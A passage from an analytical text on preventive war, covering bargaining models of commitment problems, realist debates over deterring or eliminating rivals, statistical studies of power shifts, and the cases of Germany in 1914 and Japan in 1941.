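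The simple condition also assumes that the actor and its rival cannot offer each other anything. It treats success as permanent and assumes that no new enemy will take the rival's place, the way Thebes replaced Athens as Sparta's enemy. It treats the danger *h* as fixed, although a rival may become dangerous because it sees an attack coming. The assumptions about success, new enemies and *h* make attacking look better than it is, and a deal, if one could hold, would make attacking look even worse.

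### Three causes with one mechanism

Powell's main result is that three apparently separate causes of war work in the same way: preventive motives, first-strike advantages, and disputes over things that are themselves sources of power. In each case, two sides share a stream of benefits and cannot commit to how they will divide it in the future. Either side can use force to secure a certain amount for itself, but force destroys part of the total, and the amount each can secure changes over time.

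Powell calls what the two sides save by avoiding war the bargaining surplus. It equals the whole stream minus the amounts the two sides could secure by fighting. Bargaining is sure to fail if the rising side's amount grows by more than the surplus from one year to the next. In the earlier example, fighting this year is worth 4 to the declining side and 2 to the rising side, out of a total of 10, so the surplus is 4. If the declining side's chance of winning falls to 0.3 next year, a war then is worth 5 to the rising side, or 4.5 today. That is a gain of 2.5, which is less than the surplus, so a deal is possible. If the chance falls to 0.1, the gain is 4.3, which is more than the surplus, so no deal can hold.

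If both sides are very patient and war would destroy a fixed share of the benefits, say a fifth, bargaining is sure to fail once the declining side expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points.

A first-strike advantage fits this pattern even if neither army is growing. A government that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to attack first, which lowers its own chance of winning. Fearon finds that no peaceful split is safe once attacking first, rather than being attacked, raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as shares of the stakes. But he does not think all offensive weapons are dangerous in this way. Weapons that make total victory and total defeat more likely, without favouring whoever moves first, may make war less attractive to governments that care most about survival.

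A similar difficulty arises when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power, because conceding it weakens the side that gives it up and so invites further demands. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Fearon believes both sides clearly wished to avoid the war that followed.

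Fearon's later work, which Powell describes, shows that it can be rational to concede something of military value. As long as small concessions change the odds only slightly, the stronger side can take what it wants in small steps, and no single step is worth a war. War can become rational when a single concession, such as a mountain pass or a river crossing, suddenly shifts the odds. If war destroys a fixed share of the benefits, Powell finds that this shift still has to be fairly large. If the share is a fifth, the shift needed to make war certain is again about 25 percentage points. Carthage's surrender of its catapults and armour was a concession of this kind.

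Powell also applies the idea within a state. Suppose a war would be worth 0.48 of the disputed benefits to a country, and its opponent would concede up to 0.68 to avoid one. The country as a whole would do better to make a deal. But suppose the faction in power keeps four fifths of whatever the country gets, and has a 90 per cent chance of staying in power after a victory but only 40 per cent after a settlement. It would then need a settlement worth about 0.81, which is more than the opponent would concede. The faction's domestic rivals would promise to look after it if it accepted a deal and lost power, but nobody could hold them to that promise either.

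### Could the rising side limit its own growth?

If a future increase in power would provoke an attack, the rising side could give up some of that increase. In the example where the declining side's chance of winning falls to 0.3, the result is a war worth 2 to the rising side. If the rising side limited its arms so that the chance fell only to 0.55, the declining side would accept peace, and the rising side would keep 5.85 out of 10 instead of 2.

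*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) makes this objection general. In most models of war, the sides bargain over territory or money while their military strength changes by itself. Chadefaux lets them bargain over strength too, so each offer divides both the territory and the resources that decide who would win a later war. He proves that war never happens in this model, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. The declining side doesn't have to trust the rising side's promises, because the rising side has given up the means to break them.

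States have sometimes responded to a shift in power with restraint or agreement instead of war. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul kept the French navy at two thirds the size of Britain's so as not to provoke an attack. In 1769 Russia won so much ground from Turkey that Austria came close to war, and the partition of Poland in 1772 gave Austria territory in compensation. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five powers when the United States was about to outbuild Britain, and led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four other countries founded in 1951, put two industries essential to war under a common authority.

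Chadefaux suspects that many more power shifts never happened because governments saw the danger and held back. This is plausible but hard to test, because a country that held back out of fear looks much like one that never wanted a larger army. In a dissertation on rising states, Fuerst likewise argues that power shifts are less dangerous than people think, because rising states have strong incentives to reassure the states they are overtaking.

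Chadefaux gives several reasons why such bargains fail. Some capabilities cannot be divided into small parts. A country cannot build a third of its first nuclear weapon, so it may have to give up either too little to satisfy its rival or so much that it becomes the one in danger. A more common problem is that growth provides both wealth and power. China could agree to scrap some ships, but it is unlikely to agree to stay poor to reassure its neighbours, and a richer China could rebuild the ships later.

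When wealth and power come from the same source, war can also result if the declining side cares a great deal about the future and the rising side cares mostly about the present. The declining side will want large concessions now to make up for its coming weakness. A patient rival might agree because it expects to recover them later, but an impatient one will not.

Chadefaux's proof also covers only two periods, so a side that gives up its resources has no time to rebuild them. The signatories of the Washington treaty did have time, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. Limits on power work best when they are slow and expensive to undo. The objection shows that a power shift alone is not enough to cause a war, but it doesn't show that the rising side will usually find something it can give up permanently.

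### Slow shifts

Powell's condition compares one year with the next, and he concludes that large, rapid shifts in the balance of power cause war. Most shifts are slower, so if only rapid ones were dangerous, ordinary economic growth would almost never be a reason to fight.

The political scientist Colin Krainin has shown that slow shifts in power can also cause war, because the declining side considers the whole path ahead, not only the next step. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, so that all present and future benefits are worth 100 in total, and a war would destroy a fifth of them. The declining side now has a 90 per cent chance of winning, but this will fall by two percentage points a year for forty years, to 10 per cent. The rising side's war value grows by less than 2 each year, while the bargaining surplus is 20, so by Powell's one-year test there is no reason for war in any of those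 years.

But fighting today is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72 to the declining side. The best peace it could hope for would give it everything for forty years, which is worth about 33, and then whatever a much stronger rival could not take by force. That remainder would be worth 28 at the time, or about 19 today. The total is about 52, so no peaceful arrangement is worth as much to it as fighting now, even though nothing dramatic ever happens.

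In practice, though, a declining state can easily justify waiting. If the rising side concedes everything for one year and the declining side then fights, the declining side can still expect about 70.7, only 1.3 less than if it fought now. A leader who doubts the forecast, or who would like to leave the decision to a successor, has an easy excuse to wait, and will have the same excuse next year. So a state in slow decline may have good reason to fight, but never good reason to fight this year. Something else, such as a quarrel between allies, will then probably decide when the war begins.

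### Arming in secret

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro raise a different objection to the usual account. They argue that shifts in power large and fast enough to cause a war almost always result from a decision to arm, and that a rival can deter such decisions. In *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a short summary of their theory, the political scientist Matthew Kocher gives the example of Japan and West Germany in the 1980s. Both were growing fast compared with the United States, but they chose not to build large militaries or nuclear weapons, and Washington never treated them as security threats. Iran was not overtaking anyone economically, but a decision to build a nuclear weapon would have changed its position completely.

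Weapons programmes take years to produce results, so a declining side that can see a programme from the start can attack before the weapons are ready. The rising side knows this, so it doesn't start one. So when arming is fully visible, the commitment problem that is supposed to cause preventive war never arises. This deterrence works only if the threat to attack is believable. In the earlier example, the declining side would attack to stop a programme that would cut its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.3, but not one that would cut it only to 0.55, so the rival could pursue the smaller programme openly without causing a war.

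War becomes possible when the declining side cannot see whether its rival is arming. Suppose again that its chance of winning is 0.6 and that fighting is worth 4. If the rival is not arming, the odds will stay the same and peace can be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. If the rival is secretly arming and the chance will fall to 0.3, peace is worth at most 1.9. The declining side should attack if it thinks there is more than about a 22 per cent chance that the rival is arming, so it could have reason to attack even if it were three quarters sure that the rival was not.

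The theory can therefore explain mistaken wars as well as justified ones. Debs and Monteiro use it to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Kocher quotes an objection from another political scientist, David Lake, who questions whether there was any uncertainty, since everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. But bad information can make people certain, and the administration could not have made this mistake if Iraq's factories had been open to view. Lake's objection is stronger against the idea that leaders calmly weigh probabilities than against the idea that hidden arming is dangerous.

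The theory also explains little about a rival whose economy is growing, because growth is usually visible and threats seldom deter it. The long, slow decline that Krainin describes can lead to war even when neither side hides anything. But for sudden shifts, Debs and Monteiro make a strong case that secrecy matters more than the shift itself.

### Why not let inspectors in?

States very rarely agree to limit their arms, even though a state that is not arming should be eager to prove it if secrecy is the problem. Inspections could provide that proof, and could also make the kind of bargain over weapons that Chadefaux describes safe to accept. But Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to limits because inspectors learn too much.

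An agreement works only if inspectors are likely enough to catch cheating that it is not worthwhile, but do not learn so much else that the inspected state becomes easy to attack. If cheating would gain a state 3 and being caught would lose it 5, inspectors need to catch it at least 60 per cent of the time. But someone who checks a base for forbidden missiles also finds out where its defences are. If every inspection good enough to reassure one side would leave the other exposed, no agreement is possible, even if neither side wants to arm. A state that admits inspectors in effect shifts power to its rival, which may then have reason to break the agreement and attack.

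Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after 1991, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Iraq blocked the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it still had weapons to hide. In the interwar period, France wanted thorough inspections to make sure Germany stayed weak, while Britain resisted them because they would have revealed how weak its own forces were. Most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each superpower could count without the other's help.

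This also helps explain why the Washington Naval Treaty, one of Chadefaux's best examples, succeeded for as long as it did. It limited battleships and other large warships, which foreign governments could track through ordinary spying without sending anyone aboard.

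## Does safety require eliminating a rival, or only deterring it?

A state that cannot trust its rival's promises or inspect its weapons can still deter it, by keeping enough forces that the rival would lose more than it gained by attacking. Or it can try to eliminate the rival, ending its power to threaten by destroying, absorbing or permanently disarming it. Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power and fear, have argued for decades about which policy makes a state safer. Offensive realists think a state is safest when no rival is strong enough to threaten it, so it should take good opportunities to gain power. Defensive realists think expansion usually provokes resistance, and that strong defences and restraint make a state safer.

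### The offensive answer

John Mearsheimer set out offensive realism in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He thinks that because no authority protects states from one another, their only reliable way to be safe is hegemony, or dominance over every other state in their region. Leaders cannot be sure what a rival wants now or will want in twenty years. In 1945 the United States was fighting Japan with China as an ally, but five years later Japan was on the American side and China was an enemy.

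In *War and International Politics*, Mearsheimer (2025) applies this reasoning to the decision to attack. The philosopher Michael Walzer defends moral limits on war but lets a country set them aside in a "supreme emergency", when it faces imminent disaster. Mearsheimer asks why a state should wait that long if it could deal with the rival before the rival threatened its survival. He doesn't consider the expense a strong objection, because a state that doesn't survive can't prosper either.

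Mearsheimer thinks a state only needs to be much stronger than its rivals and should not wipe them out. Once a dangerous rival is no longer a great power, he sees no reason to go further. He expects a policy like Rome's destruction of Carthage to backfire, because a great power that expects annihilation will fight to the last and almost every other state will join against the attacker for fear of being next. The attacker also loses a possible ally. After 1945, for example, the United States needed West Germany and Japan to help contain the Soviet Union.

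This moderation is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with his premise that nobody can know what a rival will want in twenty years. If that is true, a victor can't know that a beaten rival will stay beaten. Germany lost its colonies and most of its army and navy in 1919, and it overran France in 1940. A victor that leaves its rival standing has to keep watching it and paying for military superiority, so the war makes deterrence cheaper but doesn't remove the need for it.

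### The defensive answer

Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the usual starting point for defensive realism, held that states care first about keeping their position, not about gaining as much power as possible. A state that grows too strong frightens the others, which then arm and form alliances. Waltz expected weaker states with a free choice to join the weaker side, because the stronger side threatens them. He also thought that nuclear weapons had made deterrence easy. A state that can retaliate after a surprise attack doesn't need to match its rival's arsenal, and it gains little from conquering anyone.

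Jervis argued that the answer depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether a state can buy weapons that are plainly useful only for defence. If an attacker has to spend three dollars to overcome every dollar of defence, two states with equal budgets can both be safe, and neither has to weaken the other. If attacking is cheaper than defending, they can't both be safe, and a state that only wants to survive has reason to behave like a conqueror.

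Charles Glaser, another defensive realist, argued that competition is itself dangerous. A state may lose an arms race, and winning one makes its rival more frightened and perhaps more willing to take risks. He also thought that states could learn something about each other's intentions. A government bent on conquest would be reluctant to give up the weapons it needs for an attack, so a government that gives them up is probably not bent on conquest.

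A rising state has trouble sending this signal because even a hostile one wants to look harmless until it has finished growing, as the political scientist Alex Weisiger points out in *Logics of War* (2013). It can show restraint now and drop it later. Glaser's argument therefore works better for two states of roughly stable strength than for the shifts in power that produce preventive wars. Jervis's question about attack and defence still matters during those shifts, since a declining state that can defend itself easily has less to fear from decline.

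### Paying every year or paying once

Powell counts the yearly cost of deterrence as a reason to fight even if power is not shifting. To see when that cost would justify a war, suppose a state has an income of 100 a year and spends 20 of it on arms, which is enough to deter its only rival. With a discount factor of 0.9, the remaining 80 a year is worth 800 today. The state could instead fight a war that costs 120 and captures nothing. If it wins, it needs no more arms and keeps the full 100 a year, which is worth 1,000 today. If it loses, it has nothing. War is therefore worth 1000*p* − 120, where *p* is the chance of victory, so it is better than deterrence only if *p* is above 0.92.

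The state needs such good odds because it is risking its whole income to save a fifth of it. Victory would save 200 in arms spending, leaving the state 80 better off after paying for the war. That gain justifies at most an 8 per cent chance of losing 1,000. If the war cost more than 200, it would not pay even if victory were certain.

Different assumptions change the result a good deal:

| Change to the example | Value of deterring | Chance of victory at which war pays |
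|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | above 92% |
| Discount factor of 0.95 | 1,600 | above 86% |
| Deterrence costs 40 a year | 600 | above 72% |
| Deterrence has a 2% chance of failing each year | 678 | above 80% |
| Other rivals remain, and arms fall only to 15 | 800 | war never pays |

The fourth row assumes that the state loses everything if deterrence fails. Even a small yearly risk of failure adds up, so this assumption makes elimination considerably more attractive. Much of the disagreement between Mearsheimer and Waltz is about the size of that risk. Nobody has a good estimate of it, because deterrence between great powers has seldom failed since 1945 and the period is too short to show whether the yearly risk is one in fifty or one in a thousand.

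War is more attractive in Powell's own version of the model, because the winner also takes over the loser's resources. If both states are very patient and neither gains by being the attacker, at least one of them prefers war whenever fighting would destroy less than they jointly spend on arms. If each spends a tenth of their combined income on arms, at least one prefers war if it would destroy less than 20 per cent of that income. The limit rises to about 27 per cent if a side's chance of winning is 10 percentage points higher when it arms for an attack and strikes than when its rival does so.

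Powell's example is President Eisenhower, who wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 about the cost of being ready at every moment to hurt the Soviet Union more than it could hurt the United States. Eisenhower thought this would deter Moscow, but he feared that paying for it indefinitely would lead to war or to some kind of dictatorship. In that case, Americans might have a duty to future generations to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". He never started that war. The United States deterred the Soviet Union until it collapsed in 1991, and for most of that time spent no more than a tenth of its national income on defence. In the numerical example, a state that spends only 10 a year on arms would save 100 by eliminating its rival, which is less than the war costs.

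Weisiger doubts that the expense of deterrence explains modern wars at all. Major wars have become extremely costly, and a war large enough to let the winner stop spending on deterrence would be among the costliest. He seems right about industrial states, and even more so about nuclear ones. The expense of deterrence is a more plausible cause of war where arms take a large share of income and one side can win quickly.

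### What the other rivals do

The last row of the table most weakens the case for elimination. If the state has several rivals, destroying one lets it cut its arms spending from 20 to 15 a year, not to zero. It then keeps 85 a year, which is worth 850, or 730 after the cost of the war. Deterring everyone is worth 800, so the war is a mistake even if victory is certain. A certain victory would be worth more than deterrence only if arms spending fell below 8 a year.

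Eliminating all the rivals in turn doesn't help. If each of four rivals accounts for 5 of the arms bill and costs 120 to defeat, the state would spend 480 to remove a burden worth 200.

So far the example assumes that the surviving rivals do not react. In practice, they learn that the attacker will attack states that merely might become dangerous. They may arm or form an alliance, just after the attacker has lost soldiers and spent money on the war. If their reaction forces it to spend 25 a year on arms, its victory is worth only 630. This happened to Sparta when Corinth and Thebes, its allies against Athens, turned on it within ten years of their victory.

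The American campaign in Korea in 1950 went wrong in a similar way. The United States had intervened to push a North Korean invasion back to the 38th parallel. Mearsheimer recounts that after a successful landing at Inchon in September, the United States invaded the North to remove the threat to South Korea for good, expecting China and the Soviet Union to stay out. China sent in a large army and drove the Americans back south. The war ended in 1953 with the front line near the 38th parallel.

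Mearsheimer adds that a great power may well be able to annihilate a minor one but gains little safety by doing so, because minor powers are seldom a serious threat. The rivals most worth eliminating are those that can fight back hardest and whose fall would alarm the most governments.

But other states do not always unite against an attacker. Italy entered the Second World War in June 1940, when France was already collapsing. Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria joined Germany later, and Weisiger attributes such alliances to opportunism or compulsion. A small state beside a victorious army may decide that resistance is hopeless, and a larger one may want a share of the spoils. Even governments that see the danger may hope that another state will do the fighting.

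In China, this kind of hesitation let the kingdom of Qin conquer all six of its main rivals between 230 and 221 BC, after centuries of competition. The six had formed alliances against Qin before, but Qin broke these up with bribes, threats and separate deals. Qi, the easternmost, stayed out while the other five fell, and then surrendered with little resistance. Qin's own dynasty collapsed about fifteen years after its victory because of rebellion at home, not defeat by a foreign coalition.

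An attacker can therefore reasonably hope that other states will fail to unite against it, especially if it moves fast and has something to offer them, but this is still a gamble. Germany's allies in 1941 were mostly weak neighbours, while its victories helped bring together Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, which had far more people and industry.

### Ways of ending a threat

A state that wants only safety should seek a lasting end to the threat with the least loss to itself. The best way to do this depends mainly on where the rival's power comes from and how quickly the rival could rebuild it.

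A limited strike makes sense when the danger comes from a few targets that take years to replace, such as a weapons plant. The state may have to strike again, but repeated strikes can still cost less than a war. With a discount factor of 0.9, a strike that costs 10 and has to be repeated every five years has a present cost of about 24, compared with 120 for the war in the example. The strikes are worthwhile if they reduce yearly arms spending by more than about 2.5. But the rival survives, with a grievance and a good reason to hide its next plant.

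Permanent disarmament is better when the rival could rebuild in many places but the victor can watch it and enforce the terms. However, it is hard to keep a rival disarmed. After 1918, France expected Germany to recover because Germany had more people and a stronger economy. France therefore wanted to annex the Rhineland, the industrial region through which any German attack would come, or make it independent. Its allies would accept only a ban on German troops there. The ban lasted until 1936, when Hitler sent his army in unopposed.

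Absorption is the most reliable solution when a rival's power comes from land, population and industry, which the rival would otherwise use to raise new armies. In the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk of March 1918, Germany made Russia give up Finland, the Baltic region, Poland, Belarus and Ukraine. The victor doesn't have to rely on an absorbed rival's promises, and the captured resources may help it deter others. But an unwilling population is expensive to govern. In the example, an occupation that cost 10 a year would reduce the value of even a certain victory to 780, less than the value of deterrence. Absorption therefore suits a victor that can use what it captures without much resistance.

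A victor that thinks the danger lies in a particular government may only need to replace it. The Allies did this in West Germany and Japan after 1945, occupying both countries for several years and then recruiting them as partners.

Physically destroying a rival is a last resort for a state that wants only safety. It has an advantage over the alternatives only if the rival could recover quickly and secretly, the victor could not supervise or govern it, and nobody else could respond. Mearsheimer, like Jervis, thinks states are much harder to destroy than Hobbes's individuals, and a failed attempt could leave enough survivors to retaliate.

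### Why preventive wars are hard to stop

A preventive attacker may be unable to settle for a limited victory. Weisiger argues that a war begun from fear of decline will continue until the declining side no longer fears its rival's rise, or has been defeated so badly that it has no hope of stopping it. Winning a battle and a border province does not remove the fear, because the rival will still overtake the attacker and can then take the province back. The attacker needs to capture the territory or industry behind the rival's growth, cripple the rival's army or change its government.

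Weisiger compares the two American wars against Iraq. In 1991 the United States drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait but did not try to overthrow Saddam Hussein. In 2003 it feared that Iraq would soon have nuclear weapons and occupied the whole country. Weisiger attributes the 1991 war mainly to a disagreement over relative strength, whereas Fearon considers it preventive. If Fearon is right, a preventive war can stop well short of conquest.

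States with large aims often need risky plans to achieve them. In 1914 Germany left its eastern frontier lightly defended to try to knock France out of the war within six weeks. Such plans can end in quick conquest or disaster, so Weisiger expects preventive wars to end in total defeat for one side more often than other wars do.

He tested the argument on wars between states over the past two centuries. He used the change in the two sides' relative strength in the years before each war as a stand-in for fear of decline. He estimated that when relative strength had changed little, the median war lasted under two months, and about 6 per cent of wars lasted more than a year. When it had changed a lot, the median was about half a year, and more than a third lasted over a year. Large shifts made settlement slower but conquest somewhat faster, as he had predicted.

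The result holds under many changes to his method, but it is not statistically significant by the usual standard if he leaves out other influences such as terrain. A bigger weakness is that a past shift in power is only a rough guide to what leaders feared would happen next.

The targets of preventive wars can also develop unlimited aims. In the Second World War, the Allies, not Germany or Japan, demanded unconditional surrender. According to Weisiger, Hitler believed that Germany would fall hopelessly behind continent-sized powers, above all Russia, unless it took most of eastern Europe. British and American leaders did not intend to destroy the German nation, so they didn't take this fear seriously as a motive and concluded that Germany was aggressive by nature and would break any agreement.

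President Roosevelt thought that changing German attitudes might take two generations, and he ruled out a deal with any German government. Churchill put more of the blame on Hitler, the Nazis and Prussia, and did not want to rule out talks with a Germany controlled by its army. Historians often say Roosevelt announced the demand for unconditional surrender at Casablanca in January 1943 to reassure Stalin that his allies would not make a separate peace. That may explain why he made the demand public, but not why Britain had already refused to negotiate in the summer of 1940, when it had no great power on its side.

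Weisiger thinks the Allied view of Hitler was mistaken, but this seems too generous to Hitler. If only conquering half a continent could relieve his fear, that fear is hard to distinguish from a desire to conquer it. Hitler had also broken the Munich agreement within six months of signing it, which gave the Allies reason to distrust him whatever they believed about German character.

The Paraguayan War of 1864–70 is better evidence for Weisiger's argument. Francisco Solano López, Paraguay's ruler, attacked Brazil and Argentina because he feared their growing strength and the alliance forming between them. Weisiger finds that he was right to fear Argentina, but that Brazil had not planned what he feared. Argentina was willing to consider negotiating, while Brazil saw López as a tyrant with limitless ambitions and refused to discuss terms. The war lasted six years and probably killed more than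 half of Paraguay's population.

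## How often has fear of a rising rival led to war?

Nobody has a reliable count of preventive wars, because few datasets record what leaders expected. Most statistical studies, like Weisiger's, use observed changes in relative strength instead.

If a preventive war succeeds, the rival never rises, so the data show no power shift that could explain the war. If Debs and Monteiro are right that the threat of attack often stops a rival from arming, those cases contain neither a power shift nor a war to count. Datasets also don't distinguish years when a government considered an attack and decided against it from other peaceful years.

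Levy adds that the usual index of national power misses sudden jumps. The index combines population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. It would barely register the Trans-Siberian Railway or Iraq's nuclear programme. It would also miss the large Czech arms sale to Egypt in 1955. That sale alarmed Israel's leaders because they thought another war was inevitable and had failed to get arms from France or the United States. Israel attacked Egypt the next year.

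### What the statistics show

An exercise in *Commitment Problems*, a political science course text, tests whether disputes are more likely to begin before larger shifts in power. It counts disputes in which one side threatened, displayed or used force, and covers pairs of states between 1816 and 2010 that were close to each other or included a major power. Each pair is scored from 0 to 1 on how much its relative power actually changed over the following year. The average score is 0.08, and a pair scores about 0.09 if one state's power grows by 10 per cent while the other's stays the same. Disputes were more likely before larger shifts, and the result was statistically significant, but the difference was too small to matter in practice. Even this small difference could partly arise because disputes lead one side to arm faster than the other.

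In *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, Lemke (2003) tested the motive itself and found that it was often present but had no consistent effect on the probability of war. Both can be true because the motive can be as common among states that don't fight as among those that do. Levy thinks such studies should use several measures of power instead of a single index, since Germany in 1914 feared Russian soldiers while Japan in 1941 feared running out of resources.

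Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson tried to measure expectations directly in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015). They built a statistical model to forecast states' future power, and used it to estimate each state's future chance of winning a war against another. When a state's estimated chance rose, its rival became more likely to start a war against it, as the theory predicts. This is better evidence than Lemke's null result because it tests the theory more directly. However, a forecast made from historical data may differ a good deal from what a frightened general expected at the time. Fear of decline probably makes war more likely, but the statistics don't establish by how much.

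Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, estimated that 19 to 33 per cent of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 were pre-emptive or preventive. His best estimate was 29 per cent, or about 23 wars. He used databases that distinguish revisionist states, which want to change the existing order, from status quo states, which don't. He reasoned that if a status quo state attacked a revisionist one, it almost certainly acted out of fear.

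The databases don't record how soon the attacker expected to be attacked, so Lindley could not separate pre-emption from prevention. Dan Reiter looked just for pre-emptive wars in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) and found three since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. If pre-emption is that rare, most of Lindley's 23 wars were preventive, and preventive wars would make up about a quarter of all major wars. This figure is rough, because some status quo states may have attacked for other reasons and Lindley's rule leaves out revisionist states that were also afraid. Such a count could miss Japan in 1941, which wanted an empire but also feared decline.

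Lindley also found that the attackers in pre-emptive and preventive wars had less than half the power of the states they attacked, while revisionist attackers had at least twice the power of their victims. He takes the weakness of the pre-emptive and preventive attackers as a sign of desperation. This finding fits poorly with the usual picture of preventive war, in which a strong state attacks a weaker one while it still can, and with Levy's view that weak states rarely start preventive wars against stronger rivals whose lead is growing.

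### Twelve wars in sixteen cases

The most famous figure comes from Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017), which lists 16 cases over the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and counts 12 that ended in war. The four exceptions are Spain's overtaking of Portugal in the late fifteenth century, the United States' overtaking of Britain in the early twentieth, the Cold War, and Germany's rise within Europe since 1990.

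Critics such as the political scientist Steve Chan object to how Allison selected his cases. Historians remember rivalries that led to great wars and can easily overlook powers that rose without much trouble. The list also mixes different kinds of war. Allison pairs Germany with Britain in 1914, but as Joseph Nye pointed out, Germany's fear of Russia was among the causes of that war. He includes the war between the United States and Japan, although Japan was not close to overtaking the United States. In several cases the rising power attacked first, whereas a simple theory of preventive war predicts that the established power would.

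Another problem is that great powers were at war 95 per cent of the time in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, according to *The Past and Future of War*. Four of Allison's 12 wars fall within that period, and two rivals would probably have fought at some point in those decades whether or not one was overtaking the other. Eight of the other 12 cases ended in war. Neither of the two cases that began after 1945 did, perhaps because of nuclear weapons.

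*The Past and Future of War* also argues that the most aggressive states have been rising powers seeking recognition and dominant powers seeking hegemony, because victory in war was historically the main way to gain standing. If so, Allison could be right that power transitions are dangerous but wrong about why, since ambition would matter more than fear. Settling this requires evidence of what leaders told one another in private, because a count of wars doesn't show their motives. There is a lot of such evidence for Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941.

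### Germany in 1914

Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, had wanted war for some time. Müller (1912), an admiral on the Kaiser's staff, recorded a meeting in December 1912 at which Moltke said "the sooner war comes, the better". Moltke argued that Germany's opponents could arm faster because German finances were limited. Admiral Tirpitz, the head of the navy, wanted to wait another year and a half. Müller complained that Moltke did not propose an ultimatum that would put the blame for a war on Russia or France, and he thought the meeting had almost no results.

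By 1914 the generals were more worried. Russia was enlarging its army and modernising its railways, and was due to finish in 1917. Levy notes that German military leaders were confident they could beat Russia alone for years to come. But they feared that from 1917 they could no longer beat Russia and France together. According to a popular history of the crisis by Mental Floss, Moltke told the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, in the spring of 1914 that "there was no alternative to waging a preventive war" while Germany could still more or less win it. *The First World War*, a history centred on Austria-Hungary, also describes Moltke urging Jagow to seize any opportunity for war, but contrasts his attitude with the political leadership's.

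The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, decided German policy along with the generals, so his views are important in judging whether the war was preventive. In July 1914 his assistant Kurt Riezler wrote in his diary that Bethmann thought the future belonged to Russia, which kept growing and weighed on Germany like a nightmare. Bethmann later admitted that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense".

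*The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 1969) uses the same diary to argue that Bethmann took a calculated risk. Bethmann wanted Austria-Hungary to defeat Serbia in a local war, which might split Russia from France and Britain. He accepted that a war with Russia and France might follow, but it was not his first choice. The plan failed when Russia ordered general mobilisation.

The political scientist Dale Copeland goes further in *The Origins of Major War* (2000). He argues that German leaders, including Bethmann, wanted a major war in July 1914 and managed the crisis so that Russia would look like the aggressor. The two accounts differ most over the last days of July, when Bethmann urged Vienna to negotiate. Copeland thinks Bethmann was trying to shift the blame. Historians who see Bethmann as a gambler think he lost his nerve when he realised Britain would probably fight.

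In a memorandum of 29 July, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, Moltke (1914) pressed Bethmann to mobilise against Russia and treated a two-front war as inevitable. Bethmann's late hesitation seems hard to explain if he had wanted a European war from the start. Jarausch's account therefore seems more convincing for Bethmann, and Copeland's for Moltke. But fear of Russia is central to both accounts. Bethmann would have been less likely to risk a continental war in 1914 if he had expected Germany to be as strong in 1917.

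Some historians disagree that fear was Germany's main motive. Fritz Fischer thought Germany was making a bid for world power, and pointed to the large annexations that Bethmann's government considered in September 1914. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a government that fears a growing Russia also has a defensive reason to want Russian territory. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads responsibility among all the powers, and his account shows that Germany could not have started this war without a quarrel in the Balkans and the decisions of several other governments.

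The timing also shows the limits of the preventive motive. Moltke reasoned much the same way in 1912, but Germany did not go to war that year or the next. As with Sparta, years of fear led to war only after a crisis involving an ally, in this case the assassination of the heir to the Austrian throne.

### Japan in 1941

In December 1941 Japan attacked the United States, which had several times its industrial output. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and had bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the American government froze Japan's assets, which in effect cut off that oil. Japan had reserves for about two years, or less if it entered a wider war. Without more oil, its fleet would eventually be stuck in port and its army stranded in China.

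Japan was also about to fall much further behind at sea. Its fleet was about 70 per cent the size of the American fleet in 1941, but Japanese planners expected the figure to fall to about 30 per cent by 1944 because the United States had begun an enormous building programme. Prime Minister Tojo told a conference in November that Japan would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing. Japan planned to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, and attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering.

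According to Levy's article and its companion pieces, Copeland considers Japan's war a desperate preventive one. The restrictive trade policies of the Depression had made Japanese leaders expect economic and military decline, and they chose war as the lesser of two evils. Levy adds a psychological explanation. People tend to take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and leaders who see only bad options may prefer a gamble to certain decline.

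Monteiro and Debs (2018) find explanations of this kind unsatisfying in *An Economic Theory of War*. A weak state has poor prospects in war as well as in peace, so weakness alone can't explain why it chooses war. They suggest that a powerful state, which they call the hegemon, may be unable to promise not to use its economic power to squeeze a weaker one, the challenger. The hegemon fears that the challenger's growth will turn into military strength, so it restricts access to raw materials or takes a large share of the gains from trade. The challenger expects this and invests less than it otherwise would, which makes peace wasteful as well as war.

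Suppose a country's output is 20 times the square root of what it invests. It will choose its investment according to how much of the output it expects to keep:

| Share of output it expects to keep | Investment | Output | Output minus investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Half | 25 | 100 | 75 |
| A fifth | 4 | 40 | 36 |

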